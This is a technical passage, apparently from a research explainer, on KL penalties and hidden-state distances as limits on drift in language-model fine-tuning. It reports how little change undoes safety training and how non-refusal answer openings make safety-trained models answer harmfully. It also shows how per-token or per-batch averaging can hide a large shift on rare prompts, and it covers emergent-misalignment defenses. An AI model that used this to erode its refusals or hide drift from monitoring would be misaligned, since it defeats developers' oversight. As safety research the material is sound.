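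If the answers grow to 5,000 tokens, the mean divergence per token falls to 0.001, but the answers are still all in French. When the code subtracts a per-answer mean from the reward, RL can therefore reduce the penalty by making answers longer. Adding 4,500 tokens on which the two models' predictions match cuts the penalty by 90 percent without undoing any of the change.

### A change on one prompt in a thousand

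Suppose the policy moves by 5 nats on one prompt in 1,000 and not at all on the others. The batch mean rises by 5/1,000 = 0.005 nats. Dividing by 500 tokens as well gives 0.00001, which a developer would probably take for rounding error. Applied to the batch mean, Pinsker's inequality limits the average change in an event's probability to 5 percentage points over the prompts. The actual average change is 0.1 points, which is within the bound, but on the one prompt the probability rose from 0.67 to 100 percent.

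In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove the general result for prefixes, that no function of the expected KL can bound the maximum. If the two models differ by 1 nat at a single prefix that occurs with probability p, and agree everywhere else, the expected KL is p and the maximum is 1. As p goes to zero, so does the expected KL, but the maximum stays at 1.

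Averaging over prompts does less harm in the penalized objective than in a training log, because the objective averages the reward over the same prompts and so keeps the trade-off on each prompt the same. At β = 0.05, a shift of 5 nats on one prompt is penalized by 0.25 units of reward on that prompt. But a controller that adjusts β, or a rule that stops training at some KL, responds only to the mean. With 32 prompts per batch, 97 percent of batches wouldn't contain the changed prompt. In a batch that did, the mean would rise by 0.16 nats, and a developer who smooths the curve over many batches would barely notice.

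### Early tokens and safety

Dilution over tokens matters most when training changes only a few positions. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in safety training. They compared the safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models on harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. The per-token KL was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

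Refusals from the safety-trained models nearly always opened with the same few words. When the experimenters supplied such an opening to the Llama base model, which had no safety training, its rate of harmful answers fell from 69 percent to between 2 and 16 percent, depending on the wording. When an answer began with something other than a refusal, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50 percent.

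Undoing safety training takes little KL per token. The safety-trained Llama model gave harmful answers to 1.5 percent of the harmful requests. Making harmful answers certain requires at least ln(1/0.015) = 4.2 nats, or 0.013 nats per token over a 325-token answer. If one prompt in 1,000 is a harmful request, this averages to 0.000013 nats per token over the whole batch.

Qi and colleagues therefore designed a fine-tuning loss with a separate strength βₜ for each position:

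loss = −Σₜ (2/βₜ) · log σ( βₜ · log( policy(yₜ) / reference(yₜ) ) )

Here σ is the logistic function, yₜ is the training token, and the reference is the safety-trained model. At the start, the gradient equals that of ordinary supervised fine-tuning. It shrinks as the policy raises a token's probability, and shrinks faster for larger βₜ. The value of βₜ is 0.5 at the first position, 2 at the next four and 0.1 afterwards. Once a token's probability has risen tenfold, the gradient is 48, 2 and 89 percent of its original size at these positions, respectively.

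After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the Llama model gave harmful answers to 88.9 percent of requests with the ordinary loss and 4.6 percent with the constrained one. Fine-tuning on harmless summarization data raised the rate to 23.4 percent with the ordinary loss and 3.2 percent with the constrained one, with nearly the same summary quality. On grade-school mathematics, the constraint lowered Llama's accuracy from 41.7 to 37.4 percent but did not lower Gemma's. The constrained loss slows change at the first five positions without capping it, and barely restricts the rest of the answer.

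Later researchers have tried to explain the concentration. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes it to larger gradients at early positions in supervised training, RLHF and DPO. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, prove a version of this. If the base model already gives the next token of a refusal a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its next-token distribution there is at most a constant times √(2ε). Once a refusal has begun, the base model can already continue it, so little remains to learn. However, the probabilities they measured at later positions were around 0.5, where √(2ε) is 1, so the theorem explains the direction of the effect better than its size. They also found that a model can stop refusing well after the opening, so protecting only the first tokens isn't enough.

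Other developers have moved the change elsewhere in the answer. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama model on examples that start with harmful text and then return to a refusal, which raised the KL at later positions. In tests where the answer began with harmful text, the model's harmful rate fell from between 42 and 57 percent to between 3 and 5 percent. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the request before it answers, and the KL peaks near the token that records the decision. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports a KL that stays high throughout answers to safety prompts and low on general ones. It averages the KL over answers separately at each position, which shows differences between positions that a single mean would hide. These averages can still hide the effect of a rare prompt.

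### Sparse changes from RL on reasoning

RL on mathematics also changes few positions, though they are less confined to the opening. In *Sparse but Critical*, Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two RL-trained versions by measuring the Jensen–Shannon divergence at each position of the trained models' answers. The divergence was near zero at more than 83 percent of positions for the version trained with DAPO, which had no KL penalty, and at more than 98 percent for the version trained with SimpleRL, a more restrictive method. On average, it was highest at the start of an answer and rose slightly again at the end. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions.

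The team then swapped tokens between the models. The base model wrote the answers, but the SimpleRL model chose the tokens where the two diverged strongly. Replacing about 38 tokens per answer, or 4 percent, raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 8 percent to over 25 percent, the SimpleRL model's own level. Inserting about 29 base-model tokens per answer into the SimpleRL model's output lowered its accuracy to 8 percent. For the stronger DAPO model, the swaps affected 8 to 10 percent of tokens. Most of the substituted base-model tokens looked reasonable to a human reader.

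If the divergence is zero at 98 percent of positions, a mean of 0.01 nats corresponds to an average of 0.5 nats over the remaining 2 percent. The mean doesn't show which positions changed, just as merging the tail of the vocabulary into one bucket doesn't show which tail tokens changed.

### Penalties on selected tokens

Some methods deliberately apply the KL penalty unevenly. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, weaken it where the reference model is uncertain. They multiply the penalty at each position by

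wₜ = ( (H_max − Hₜ) / H_max )ᵃ

where Hₜ is the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution, H_max is the highest possible entropy, and the exponent a controls how fast the weight falls.

The experiment on the weighted penalty used an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 that had learned to add numbers of up to seven digits and was then trained with RL on eight-digit numbers. Success depended on a few *critical tokens*, where the model had to process the extra digit and was unusually uncertain. The model learned the task much better with the weighted penalty than with the ordinary one. Its probability of choosing correctly at two critical tokens rose and stayed high, whereas under the ordinary penalty it often fell back to its starting level. The experiment measured accuracy on one artificial task and didn't test whether other behavior changed.

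The true KL at a position is the weighted value divided by wₜ, so the weighted value still bounds the true KL unless the reference distribution is uniform, though the bound can be very loose. Suppose the reference model is evenly split between refusing a borderline request and answering it, with one opening token for each. With Gemma's vocabulary, the weight is 0.56 at a = 10 and 0.003 at a = 100. A policy that never refuses has moved by 0.69 nats, but at a = 100 this counts as only 0.002. The weighting is therefore weakest on requests where the reference model's behavior was least settled, which may include those that matter most for safety.

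*Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies a KL penalty to only some tokens during supervised fine-tuning. At each step, its method, EKSFT, selects the 20 percent of tokens with the highest entropy under the policy and the 20 percent with the highest KL from the reference model. It replaces the imitation loss on these tokens with a KL penalty and an entropy bonus. The two groups overlap, so the penalty covers about 27 percent of tokens. The other 73 percent have the ordinary imitation loss and no KL term.

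The tokens left out of the KL penalty are still partly constrained. Each has a KL no higher than the lowest value in the top 20 percent, and the code ranks the tokens again at every step, so the mean KL over all tokens is at most twice the mean over the penalized ones. But this bound holds only on the training texts, and the cutoff is relative, so it rises if every token drifts. No KL term penalizes a token until it enters the top 20 percent by one of the two measures.

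After training on 3,000 mathematics solutions, Qwen3-4B averaged 41.7 percent accuracy on four benchmarks with EKSFT and 41.0 percent with ordinary fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B averaged 43.1 and 39.1 percent. Applying the same KL and entropy terms to every token, while still imitating the whole text, gave lower accuracy on all four benchmarks. The choice of tokens also mattered, since masking a random 10 percent lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 45.7 to 35.0 percent. Liu and colleagues also found that the model's weights changed less than in ordinary fine-tuning, but they didn't measure how its outputs changed on unrelated prompts.

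A mask can also remove the tokens that have drifted most. PyTorch documents an option in its RL library that drops a token from the loss when its k2 estimate exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, this removes any token whose probability has changed by more than a factor of 1.56. The mask keeps the reward from pushing that token further, but it also keeps a KL term inside the same loss from pulling it back. The mean divergence over the remaining tokens is small because the mask has excluded the tokens with large estimates.

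### Why developers average anyway

A summed penalty depends on the length of the answer. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) writes the sum as length times mean, so a fixed β weights the mean by β times the length. With β = 0.005 and a mean divergence of 0.01 nats per token, the penalty is 0.025 units of reward for a 500-token answer and 3.3 for a 65,536-token answer. If the reward for a correct solution is 1, the policy does better by keeping its answers short, even when the problem needs more work. With a mean, the same β can be used across datasets, models and length limits, and logs from different runs are easier to compare.

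It is less clear which mean to use. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL training, describes two runs that differ only in the line of code that averages the loss, yet one drifts toward concise answers and the other toward rambling. A mean over all tokens gives long answers more influence, and *EviRover* (2026) argues that this suits agents poorly because their outputs vary so widely in length. In a batch with fifteen answers of 500 tokens and one of 65,536, the long answer gets 90 percent of the weight. Averaging within each answer first removes this imbalance, but then a token in a short answer counts for far more than one in a long answer. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) finds neither method fully satisfactory. These arguments concern the reward part of the loss, but a KL term averaged the same way gets the same weights.

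A developer can get steady training from a mean and still log the summed KL, since the code has already computed every term.

### Maxima, quantiles and caps

Capping the summed KL of each prompt at c nats would ensure that no event's probability changes by more than √(c/2) on any prompt in the set, a guarantee that averaging loses. The cap would also block useful learning on the prompts where behavior most needs to change. Checking the cap requires several answers per prompt, because an estimate from one answer is noisy, and the largest of 1,000 noisy estimates is usually too high.

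Quantiles are less sensitive to noise but don't measure how large the divergences beyond them are. If one of 1,000 prompts has moved by 5 nats and the rest haven't moved, the 99th percentile is still zero. The mean over the worst 1 percent of prompts is 0.5 nats, a hundred times the ordinary mean. Since that 1 percent contains ten prompts, no single prompt's divergence can exceed ten times their mean.

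The experiments with such rules concern trust regions, which compare the trained policy with the one that generated the batch, so they show the rules' drawbacks better than the benefits the rules might have with a frozen reference. Li and colleagues discard an entire answer if the KL at any position exceeds a threshold, which removes long answers more often. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, the rule discards about 5 percent of 500-token answers and 80 percent of 16,000-token ones. In their tests with an 8-billion-parameter model, a loose limit on the maximum KL and a loose limit on the average each failed to keep training stable, but using both succeeded. Discarding an answer also does not bring the two policies closer together.

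Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, object that averaging divergence over a whole answer lets later agreement offset a large early shift. They instead limit the running average at every prefix, with a stricter limit on each token near the start. For base models, they set the limit on the running average from the 90th percentile of the answer's own divergences, so it rises with drift, and they confine it to a fixed range. With a 30-billion-parameter model, accuracy on three years of the AIME was 54.8 percent under this rule, 49.0 percent under a limit on the whole-answer average and 20.3 percent under a limit on the maximum. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the maximum rule trailed the average rule by less than two points. Randomly reassigning the position limits within each answer lowered accuracy, which suggests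 that stricter limits on early tokens helped.

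## Distances between hidden states

Some penalties compare the two models before either has produced a probability. The training code runs the policy and the reference model over the same text, reads their hidden states at chosen layers and token positions, and adds the squared distance between them to the loss:

penalty = λ · Σ over layers ℓ Σ over positions t ‖ h_policy(ℓ, t) − h_reference(ℓ, t) ‖²

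where λ sets the penalty's strength. A hidden state with 2,048 entries is 125 times smaller than a vector of 256,000 logits, and the code can skip the reference model's layers above the last one compared. On fixed texts, it can also store the reference states in advance. But the penalty never looks at the outputs, so it limits behavioral drift only if similar hidden states lead to similar probabilities.

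### A bound at the last layer

Similar hidden states lead to similar token probabilities if both models share a frozen unembedding and the penalty applies to the final hidden state after the last normalization step, which rescales the vector before it is multiplied by the unembedding. Let Δh be the difference between the two models' final states at one position, and let w_v be the unembedding row for token v. The logit of token v changes by δ_v = w_v · Δh.

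Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences among the δ_v matter. By Taylor's theorem, the KL is an integral over the variance of these changes:

KL(reference ‖ policy) = ∫₀¹ (1 − s) · Varₛ(δ) ds

Here Varₛ is the variance of δ_v over tokens drawn from an intermediate distribution, whose logits lie a fraction s of the way from the reference model's to the policy's. The formula for the reverse KL uses the weight s instead of 1 − s.

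Let D be the largest distance between any two unembedding rows. No two logit changes can then differ by more than D‖Δh‖. The variance of a quantity confined to an interval is at most a quarter of the interval's squared length, and either weight integrates to one half. In both directions, therefore,

KL ≤ D² ‖Δh‖² / 8

A developer can compute D once from the weights. S is the sum of the squared distances in each answer, averaged over answers that the policy generates. The reverse KL over whole answers is at most D²S/8. This surrogate passes the earlier test because the constant is known and the bound is zero when S = 0.

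Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, prove a looser bound, ½σ²‖Δh‖², where σ is the unembedding's largest singular value, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The bound with D is always at least twice as tight, and at least 125 times as tight if the unembedding has 256,000 rows of equal length and the hidden state has 2,048 entries.

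Even the tighter bound is a poor estimate of the actual KL, because the effect of a shift depends on its direction. Suppose a model has only two tokens, "yes" and "no", whose rows are 10 apart, so D = 10. The table shows what happens when training shifts the final hidden state.

| Reference odds | Shift in the hidden state | Squared distance | Bound | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
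| Even | 0.04 along the row difference | 0.0016 | 0.02 | 0.0199 | 0.0196 |
| Even | 0.4 along the row difference | 0.16 | 2 | 1.325 | 0.603 |
| 999 to 1 for "yes" | 0.4 along the row difference, toward "yes" | 0.16 | 2 | 0.003 | 0.0009 |
| Even | 40 at right angles to the row difference | 1,600 | 20,000 | 0 | 0 |

When two tokens start at even odds, a shift of 0.4 along the row difference changes the log-odds by 4, which raises one token's probability from 50 to 98 percent. A shift of 40 at right angles to the row difference changes both logits equally, so the probabilities stay the same even though the penalty is 10,000 times larger.

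In the first row, the bound is almost exact, so no smaller constant would work in general. With D = 10, guaranteeing a KL of at most 0.02 nats over a 500-token answer requires the squared distances to sum to no more than 0.0016. That allows a typical shift of only 0.0018 per token. A developer who enforced this limit would also block most harmless changes.

### What breaks the bound

The distance between hidden states at a given layer does not bound the KL if later layers are trainable. Suppose the policy matches the reference model exactly at layer 20. Training can still change layers 21 and above to produce any output, so the KL can be arbitrarily large even though the distance is zero. If the later layers are frozen, an exact match at every position guarantees the same output. For a near match, the bound must account for how much the later layers amplify a difference, which varies with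 the input.

Training the unembedding has a similar effect. If training swaps the rows for "yes" and "no" and leaves the hidden states unchanged, the policy gives each token the other's former probability, but the distance between hidden states is again zero. Some models use the same matrix for the input embeddings and the unembedding, so training the input embeddings changes the unembedding too.

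The distance between final hidden states also stops bounding behavioral drift if it is measured before normalization. Normalization divides a state by its own size, so doubling a state's length barely changes the output, even though it moves the state by a distance equal to its original length. A shift of a given length changes the output more when the state is short.

Averaging the distance over positions preserves the bound but makes a shift at a single position look small, just as it does with the KL. The shift of 0.4 in the table, at one position out of 500, gives a mean squared distance of 0.00032, and code that also averages over the 2,048 entries of the hidden state would log 0.00000016. The bound fails if the hidden states themselves are averaged before they are compared, because opposite shifts at different positions then cancel.

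Finally, as with the KL itself, a small distance guarantees nothing at prefixes where the code didn't measure it.

### Direction in real models

In the two-token case, a long shift can leave the relative probabilities exactly unchanged. A real vocabulary has too many tokens for that, but the direction of a shift still has a large effect on the probabilities. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, measured this effect at the final hidden state of ten open models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. Xu selected the 5 percent of hidden-state directions that the unembedding amplifies least. On 1,024 web texts, Xu replaced each state's component in those directions with its average value and compared the result with random changes of the same length.

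The changes in the weakest directions moved the logits less than the random changes did, but produced a KL several times as large on average. This happened because the few most likely tokens often differ along the weakest directions, even though the vocabulary as a whole hardly varies there. After a sentence about pouring milk, for example, "cup" and "glass" may both be likely, and a small change in the difference between their logits determines which one ranks first.

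This result is also evidence against penalizing the squared distance between logits. This penalty gives every pair of tokens equal weight, though nearly all pairs consist of tokens the model would never output. It would therefore penalize random changes more than Xu's changes, even though the random ones matter less. In a related test, Xu compressed the unembedding by removing the directions it amplifies least. Compared with removing random directions, this disturbed the logits less in almost every model but damaged next-token prediction more in all of them.

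The average effect comes from a minority of texts. Changes along the weakest directions produced a larger KL than random changes in only 47 to 68 percent of texts, depending on the model, and the tenth of texts with the largest excess loss accounted for most of the total excess. Xu also made these changes by hand, so the experiment doesn't show how often fine-tuning moves hidden states this way.

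In *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) found even larger differences at earlier layers. They computed which hidden-state directions affect the next-token distribution most and least, then made changes of equal length along each. At almost every layer, the resulting KL differed by orders of magnitude between the two, and the gap usually widened toward the output. They tested only the prediction at one target position, but a direction that hardly affects the next token can still affect later tokens, because later positions attend to the same hidden states.

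### Similar outputs from different hidden states

A small KL doesn't imply similar hidden states, so the converse of the bound is false. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves this for models that compute probabilities as language models do, by applying softmax to the dot products of a hidden state with each token's unembedding vector.

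It is known that if two models give identical outputs on every input, and their hidden states and unembedding vectors each span the whole space, then their hidden states are related by an invertible linear transformation. The hidden states can still be far apart. For example, rotating every final hidden state and every unembedding row in the same way leaves all the logits unchanged, but a squared-distance penalty would penalize the rotation as drift.

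Nielsen and colleagues show that two models can have nearly identical outputs even when their hidden states are far from any linear relation. For any KL above zero, however small, there is such a pair of models within that KL of each other.

One construction compares two models. In the first, every unembedding vector has the same length ρ, and each input's hidden state points most closely toward the vector of its correct token. The second model assigns the same set of vectors to different tokens, then moves each hidden state so that it makes the same angle as before with the correct token's new vector. Tokens that were neighbors in the first model can be far apart in the second. As ρ grows, both models put nearly all their probability on the same correct token, so the KL divergence between them goes to zero. The hidden states don't change as ρ grows, and the closest alternatives to the correct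 token still differ between the models.

When each input has one correct label, two models can both fit a dataset almost perfectly and still have very different hidden states. In networks trained to classify small images, Nielsen and colleagues found some pairs that performed similarly well but had substantially different representations.

The theorem compares two models that may have unrelated unembeddings, whereas a policy starts as a copy of its reference model. If the unembedding is frozen, the policy can't reproduce the construction's second model at the final layer, but the underlying mechanism still applies. In the third row of the two-token table, where the reference model is already confident, a shift of 0.4 causes a KL of only 0.0009 to 0.003 nats, and the same shift causes even less as the model becomes more confident. When a hidden-state penalty is applied at an earlier layer,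 trainable later layers can also compensate for a change that the penalty counts in full.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proves that models with similar logits have linearly similar representations. By contrast, KL limits the logit distance only under strong assumptions, and the resulting guarantees mean little in typical cases. In the paper's distillation experiments, matching the teacher's logits preserved the structure of the teacher's representations better than minimizing KL did. This matters to a developer who wants classifiers trained on the reference model's hidden states to keep working. For limiting behavioral drift, it is another reason why a logit distance penalizes changes that have no visible effect.

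In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming. Under supervised fine-tuning, the distance from the starting model's representations grew from one checkpoint to the next while some behaviors, such as sycophancy, partly returned to their original level, so a developer who tracked only the distance would have missed that recovery.

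A narrower measurement followed behavior more closely. For seven concepts, including refusal and power-seeking, Elcock and colleagues computed the average hidden state for examples with and without the behavior, and tracked the gap between the two averages. Changes in this gap correlated with changes in the matching behavior, with absolute correlations from 0.57 to 0.95, but the sign varied. A shrinking gap went with a worse score for refusal and a better score for power-seeking, so a developer can't interpret the gap without also testing the behavior.

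In the same experiments, a KL penalty on the outputs also reduced internal change, although no theorem guarantees this. Raising the penalty coefficient from zero to 0.5 lowered the average change in alignment scores from 4.7 to 2.3 percentage points. In one model trained on mathematics, the refusal gap was 87 percent of its original size at a coefficient of 0.05 and 92 percent at higher coefficients.

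### LDIFS in image models

The best-known hidden-state penalty comes from computer vision. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) introduced it as LDIFS, short for "ℓ2 distance in feature space", in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*. They used CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images, and fine-tuned its image encoder on ten tasks, such as recognizing car models, traffic signs and satellite views.

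Mukhoti and colleagues found that fine-tuning an encoder on one task made it worse at others, with all six existing fine-tuning methods they tried. They measured this by training a linear classifier on the encoder's features for another task, before and after fine-tuning, and comparing its accuracy. The method that lost least penalized the distance between the old and new weights, which suggested that staying close to the original model helps. Penalizing the distance between the old and new features worked better still, with little or no loss of accuracy on the fine-tuning task.

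LDIFS compares features from several layers because preserving only the last layer's features was not effective. This is compatible with the bound, which holds only at the last layer, because the bound concerns output probabilities. Mukhoti and colleagues wanted new classifiers to be able to use the features, and didn't need the original output probabilities to stay the same. They also measured forgetting directly from the features, so a penalty on feature distance limits almost exactly what they measured. A language model's refusals or insults depend on its output probabilities, so success with image features is weak evidence that the penalty would control them.

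### LDIFS and KL against emergent misalignment

Kaczér and colleagues compared LDIFS with a KL penalty in language models, as defenses against the emergent misalignment described earlier. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets of subtly harmful answers, one of code with hidden security flaws and three of bad legal, medical and security advice. Each run used 5,400 examples for one epoch, with LoRA adapters of rank 32.

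The LDIFS penalty compared hidden states at every fifth layer and all token positions, with a coefficient of 1.0. The KL penalty had a coefficient of 0.1. Both used only the training texts.

After training, the models answered 24 open-ended questions unrelated to the training subject, and GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Kaczér and colleagues also asked 30 held-out questions from each training domain, where misaligned answers show that the model has learned from its training data. A good defense reduces general misalignment without weakening this narrow learning, because a company that sells fine-tuning wants its customers' training to work.

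| Training data | General misalignment: no penalty | KL | LDIFS | Misalignment in the training domain: no penalty | KL | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 51.6% | 25.7% | 53.0% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 2.2% | 26.8% | 22.7% | 8.7% | 22.0% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 1.6% | 20.2% | 51.7% | 35.8% | 51.3% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 24.4% | 16.8% | 6.6% | 17.7% |

The KL penalty cut general misalignment by 90 to 92 percent on every dataset. It also reduced incoherent answers, from 22.7 to 2.3 percent after training on legal data. With LDIFS, general misalignment stayed within two percentage points of the unpenalized result. Before fine-tuning, the model's general misalignment rate was 0.08 percent.

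Each score comes from a single run, and the appendix reports 3.0 percent instead of 2.2 for the legal data under the same KL coefficient, so small differences between scores mean little. The judge was a cheaper model than the one used in the original work on emergent misalignment, though the ranking of methods stayed stable when GPT-4o judged a subset. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the KL penalty lowered general misalignment from 40.8 to 5.8 percent on the legal data and from 35.4 to 2.5 percent on the medical data. Kaczér and colleagues report no LDIFS results for that model.

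The KL penalty cut misalignment in the training domain by between 31 and 62 percent, so it suppressed part of what the model would have learned from the data as well as the unwanted generalization. It interfered with learning most on the synthetic operator-swap task, in which the model must simplify arithmetic expressions after the symbols have changed meaning. If plus and times swap meanings, for example, "4 + 2" equals 8.

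With the usual meanings, the model scored 48 percent after training with the KL penalty and 37 percent after training without a penalty. On the three versions with changed meanings, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30, 34 and 38 percent, and LDIFS reached 29, 35 and 38 percent. Training with the KL penalty left the scores where they were before training, at 0, 1 and 0 percent.

On other tasks, the penalties reduced accuracy less or not at all. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the model went from 0 to 41.6 percent correct without a penalty, 44.6 percent with KL and 39.5 percent with LDIFS. In RL on grade-school mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 66 to 91 percent without a penalty and to 88 percent with a KL coefficient of 0.1. With a coefficient of 1.0, it fell to 61 percent.

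Two other defenses did better overall. Adding 5 percent of carefully chosen safe examples to the training data lowered general misalignment by about 95 percent on average and left learning in the training domain intact. The other defense also acted on hidden states, but along one chosen direction. It added a vector associated with "evil" answers to the hidden states during training, so that the weights would shift less in that direction. This lowered general misalignment by about as much, but it interfered with RL and with some learning in the training domain.

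### Whether LDIFS constrained anything

The experiment doesn't show that keeping hidden states close fails to prevent misalignment, because LDIFS appears to have changed almost nothing. General misalignment, learning in the training domain and operator swapping all stayed close to their unpenalized levels. A penalty strong enough to hold the hidden states in place should have slowed at least some of that learning.

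Kaczér and colleagues varied both coefficients over a hundredfold range. For the legal data, the results were:

| Coefficient | KL: general misalignment | KL: training domain | LDIFS: general misalignment | LDIFS: training domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 25.3% | 22.7% | 25.3% | 22.7% |
| 0.01 | 23.5% | 22.1% | 26.8% | 21.5% |
| 0.03 | 18.4% | 19.6% | 26.0% | 21.4% |
| 0.1 | 3.0% | 9.2% | 26.9% | 20.4% |
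| 0.3 | 0.04% | 0.6% | 25.3% | 22.2% |
| 1.0 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 26.8% | 22.0% |

Increasing the KL penalty suppressed general misalignment and then nearly all learning. The LDIFS columns barely change with the coefficient for any of the four datasets. Kaczér and colleagues noted this and used a coefficient of 1.0 in the main comparison because it was the largest they had tried. They don't report the distance between hidden states at any coefficient, so we can't tell whether the penalty reduced it.

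The coefficients are a poor guide to the strength of the penalty, because it also depends heavily on whether the code sums or averages each term. Qwen2.5-7B has hidden states with 3,584 entries, so five layers and 200 tokens give about 3.6 million entries. If each entry changes by 0.01, the sum of squares is 358, which would be far larger than an ordinary imitation loss of at most a few nats per token. The mean of the squares is 0.0001, which would have no noticeable effect. The published formula uses a sum, but the flat results look more like those of a mean.

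The KL penalty, by contrast, appears to have been stronger than its coefficient of 0.1 implies. If the correct next token has probability q under the reference model, learning to produce it every time lowers the imitation loss by ln(1/q) and adds only 0.1 · ln(1/q) in reverse KL penalty, provided the code averages both terms in the same way. The policy should then have learned the swapped operators, but it failed completely. Perhaps the code summed the KL over tokens and averaged the imitation loss.

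If LDIFS kept the distance small, its failure has two possible explanations under the bound. First, Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so comparing every fifth layer can leave trainable layers after the last one compared. Second, the squared distance treats all directions alike, and misalignment might need only a small shift in a direction to which the output is sensitive. The choice of texts can't fully explain the failure, since the KL penalty worked with the same texts.

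Logging the distance between hidden states would show whether the penalty constrained it. If a larger coefficient reduced the distance tenfold and misalignment stayed at 25 percent, the surrogate would have failed. If the distance hardly changed, the run would be much like training without a penalty. Until someone measures this, the experiment is good evidence that LDIFS at these settings doesn't protect a language model, but weak evidence about hidden-state penalties in general.

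### Distances weighted by their effect on the output

Several methods from 2026 replace the plain squared distance with one that counts each direction according to its effect on the output. For a small shift in the final hidden state, the KL in either direction is approximately

KL ≈ ½ · Δhᵀ F Δh, with F = Wᵀ ( diag(p) − p pᵀ ) W

where W is the unembedding, p is the reference model's next-token distribution, and diag(p) is a matrix with p on its diagonal. F is the Fisher information matrix, and the formula equals half the variance of the logit changes when tokens are drawn from p. For the shift of 40 at right angles in the two-token case, it correctly gives zero.

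Entesari and colleagues use this distance to steer a frozen model without training it. For each prompt, their method searches for vectors that raise a reward when added to the final hidden states, and penalizes the vectors by the weighted distance. It estimates F once, from the unsteered model's answers. They prove that the penalty's gradient matches the gradient of the full KL over an answer, including effects on later tokens, up to an error that grows with the square of the steering vectors' size. In tests on four models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters, the method reached the highest average reward in six of seven settings.

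The weighted distance approximates the KL only for small shifts, and Entesari and colleagues point out that it can be larger or smaller than the KL. It can be far too small when a token is rare under the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives "no" a probability of one in a million, and a shift of 1.6 along the row difference raises its log-odds by 16. The policy now says "no" 90 percent of the time. The reverse KL is 12.1 nats, but the weighted distance is only 0.00013, because F weights each token by its probability under the reference model. The plain bound, D²‖Δh‖²/8, is 32 nats, which is loose but still above the KL. Weighting by local effect avoids penalizing harmless shifts, but it also removes most of the protection against behavior that the reference model almost never shows.

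To apply F at an earlier layer, the code replaces it with JᵀFJ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the final hidden state with respect to the earlier one. *FishBack* (2026) uses this weight to measure the effect of steering at an intermediate layer, including unwanted changes among tokens unrelated to the steered concept. The weight reflects the later layers as they were when the code computed J. Fine-tuning can change those layers, and with them the output, without changing the hidden states at the compared layer. The weighted distance is then zero, as is the plain one.

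Mudarisov and colleagues tested such a weight in training. They compressed models by replacing some weight matrices with smaller factors, then trained the compressed models to match the originals, with and without a weighted penalty on errors in the hidden states. The penalty improved prediction in 9 of 14 matched runs when added to a reverse-KL loss, and in 10 of 14 when added to a variant called skew KL. It helped in 8 of 14 runs with a forward-KL loss but made the average result worse. Every run with the penalty also used a divergence between outputs, so these results don't show that the penalty could replace one.

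The weighting also removes much of the computational saving that makes hidden-state distances attractive. Building F explicitly for a vocabulary of 256,000 and hidden states of 2,048 entries takes about a trillion multiplications per position. Entesari and colleagues describe a way to avoid building F by multiplying vectors by the unembedding, but each product takes as much arithmetic as computing a full set of logits. At the final layer, a developer who can do that much arithmetic can compute the exact next-token KL, which remains accurate for large shifts.

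## Penalties on sparse autoencoder features

A distance between hidden states, weighted or not, doesn't indicate which behavior has changed. The individual entries of a hidden state are little help, because most respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find directions with clearer meanings, such as French text or list formatting. An SAE rewrites a hidden state h as a much longer vector c, nearly all of it zeros, and then rebuilds h from c:

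c = ReLU(W_enc h + b),  ĥ = W_decᵀ c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each entry of c is a *feature*. SAE training minimizes the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty on the size of the features, which keeps most of them at zero. Google's Gemma Scope collection includes SAEs with 16,384 features for every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In Gemma-2-2B, fewer than 50 of these features typically have significant values at once, so a penalty on them compares far fewer numbers than a KL over 256,000 tokens. The penalty can also be limited to chosen features.

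### How FPO computes its penalty

Feature-level constrained Preference Optimization (FPO), the method of Yin and colleagues, trains on pairs of answers, as DPO does. For a prompt x with preferred answer y_w and rejected answer y_l, the loss is −log σ(u), where σ is the logistic function and

u = (β/|y_w|) · log policy(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) · log policy(y_l | x) − γ − δ

Here |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. The margin γ is the same difference of log-probabilities under the reference model, and δ is the feature penalty. To compute it, the code measures a distance S(x, y) for each answer:

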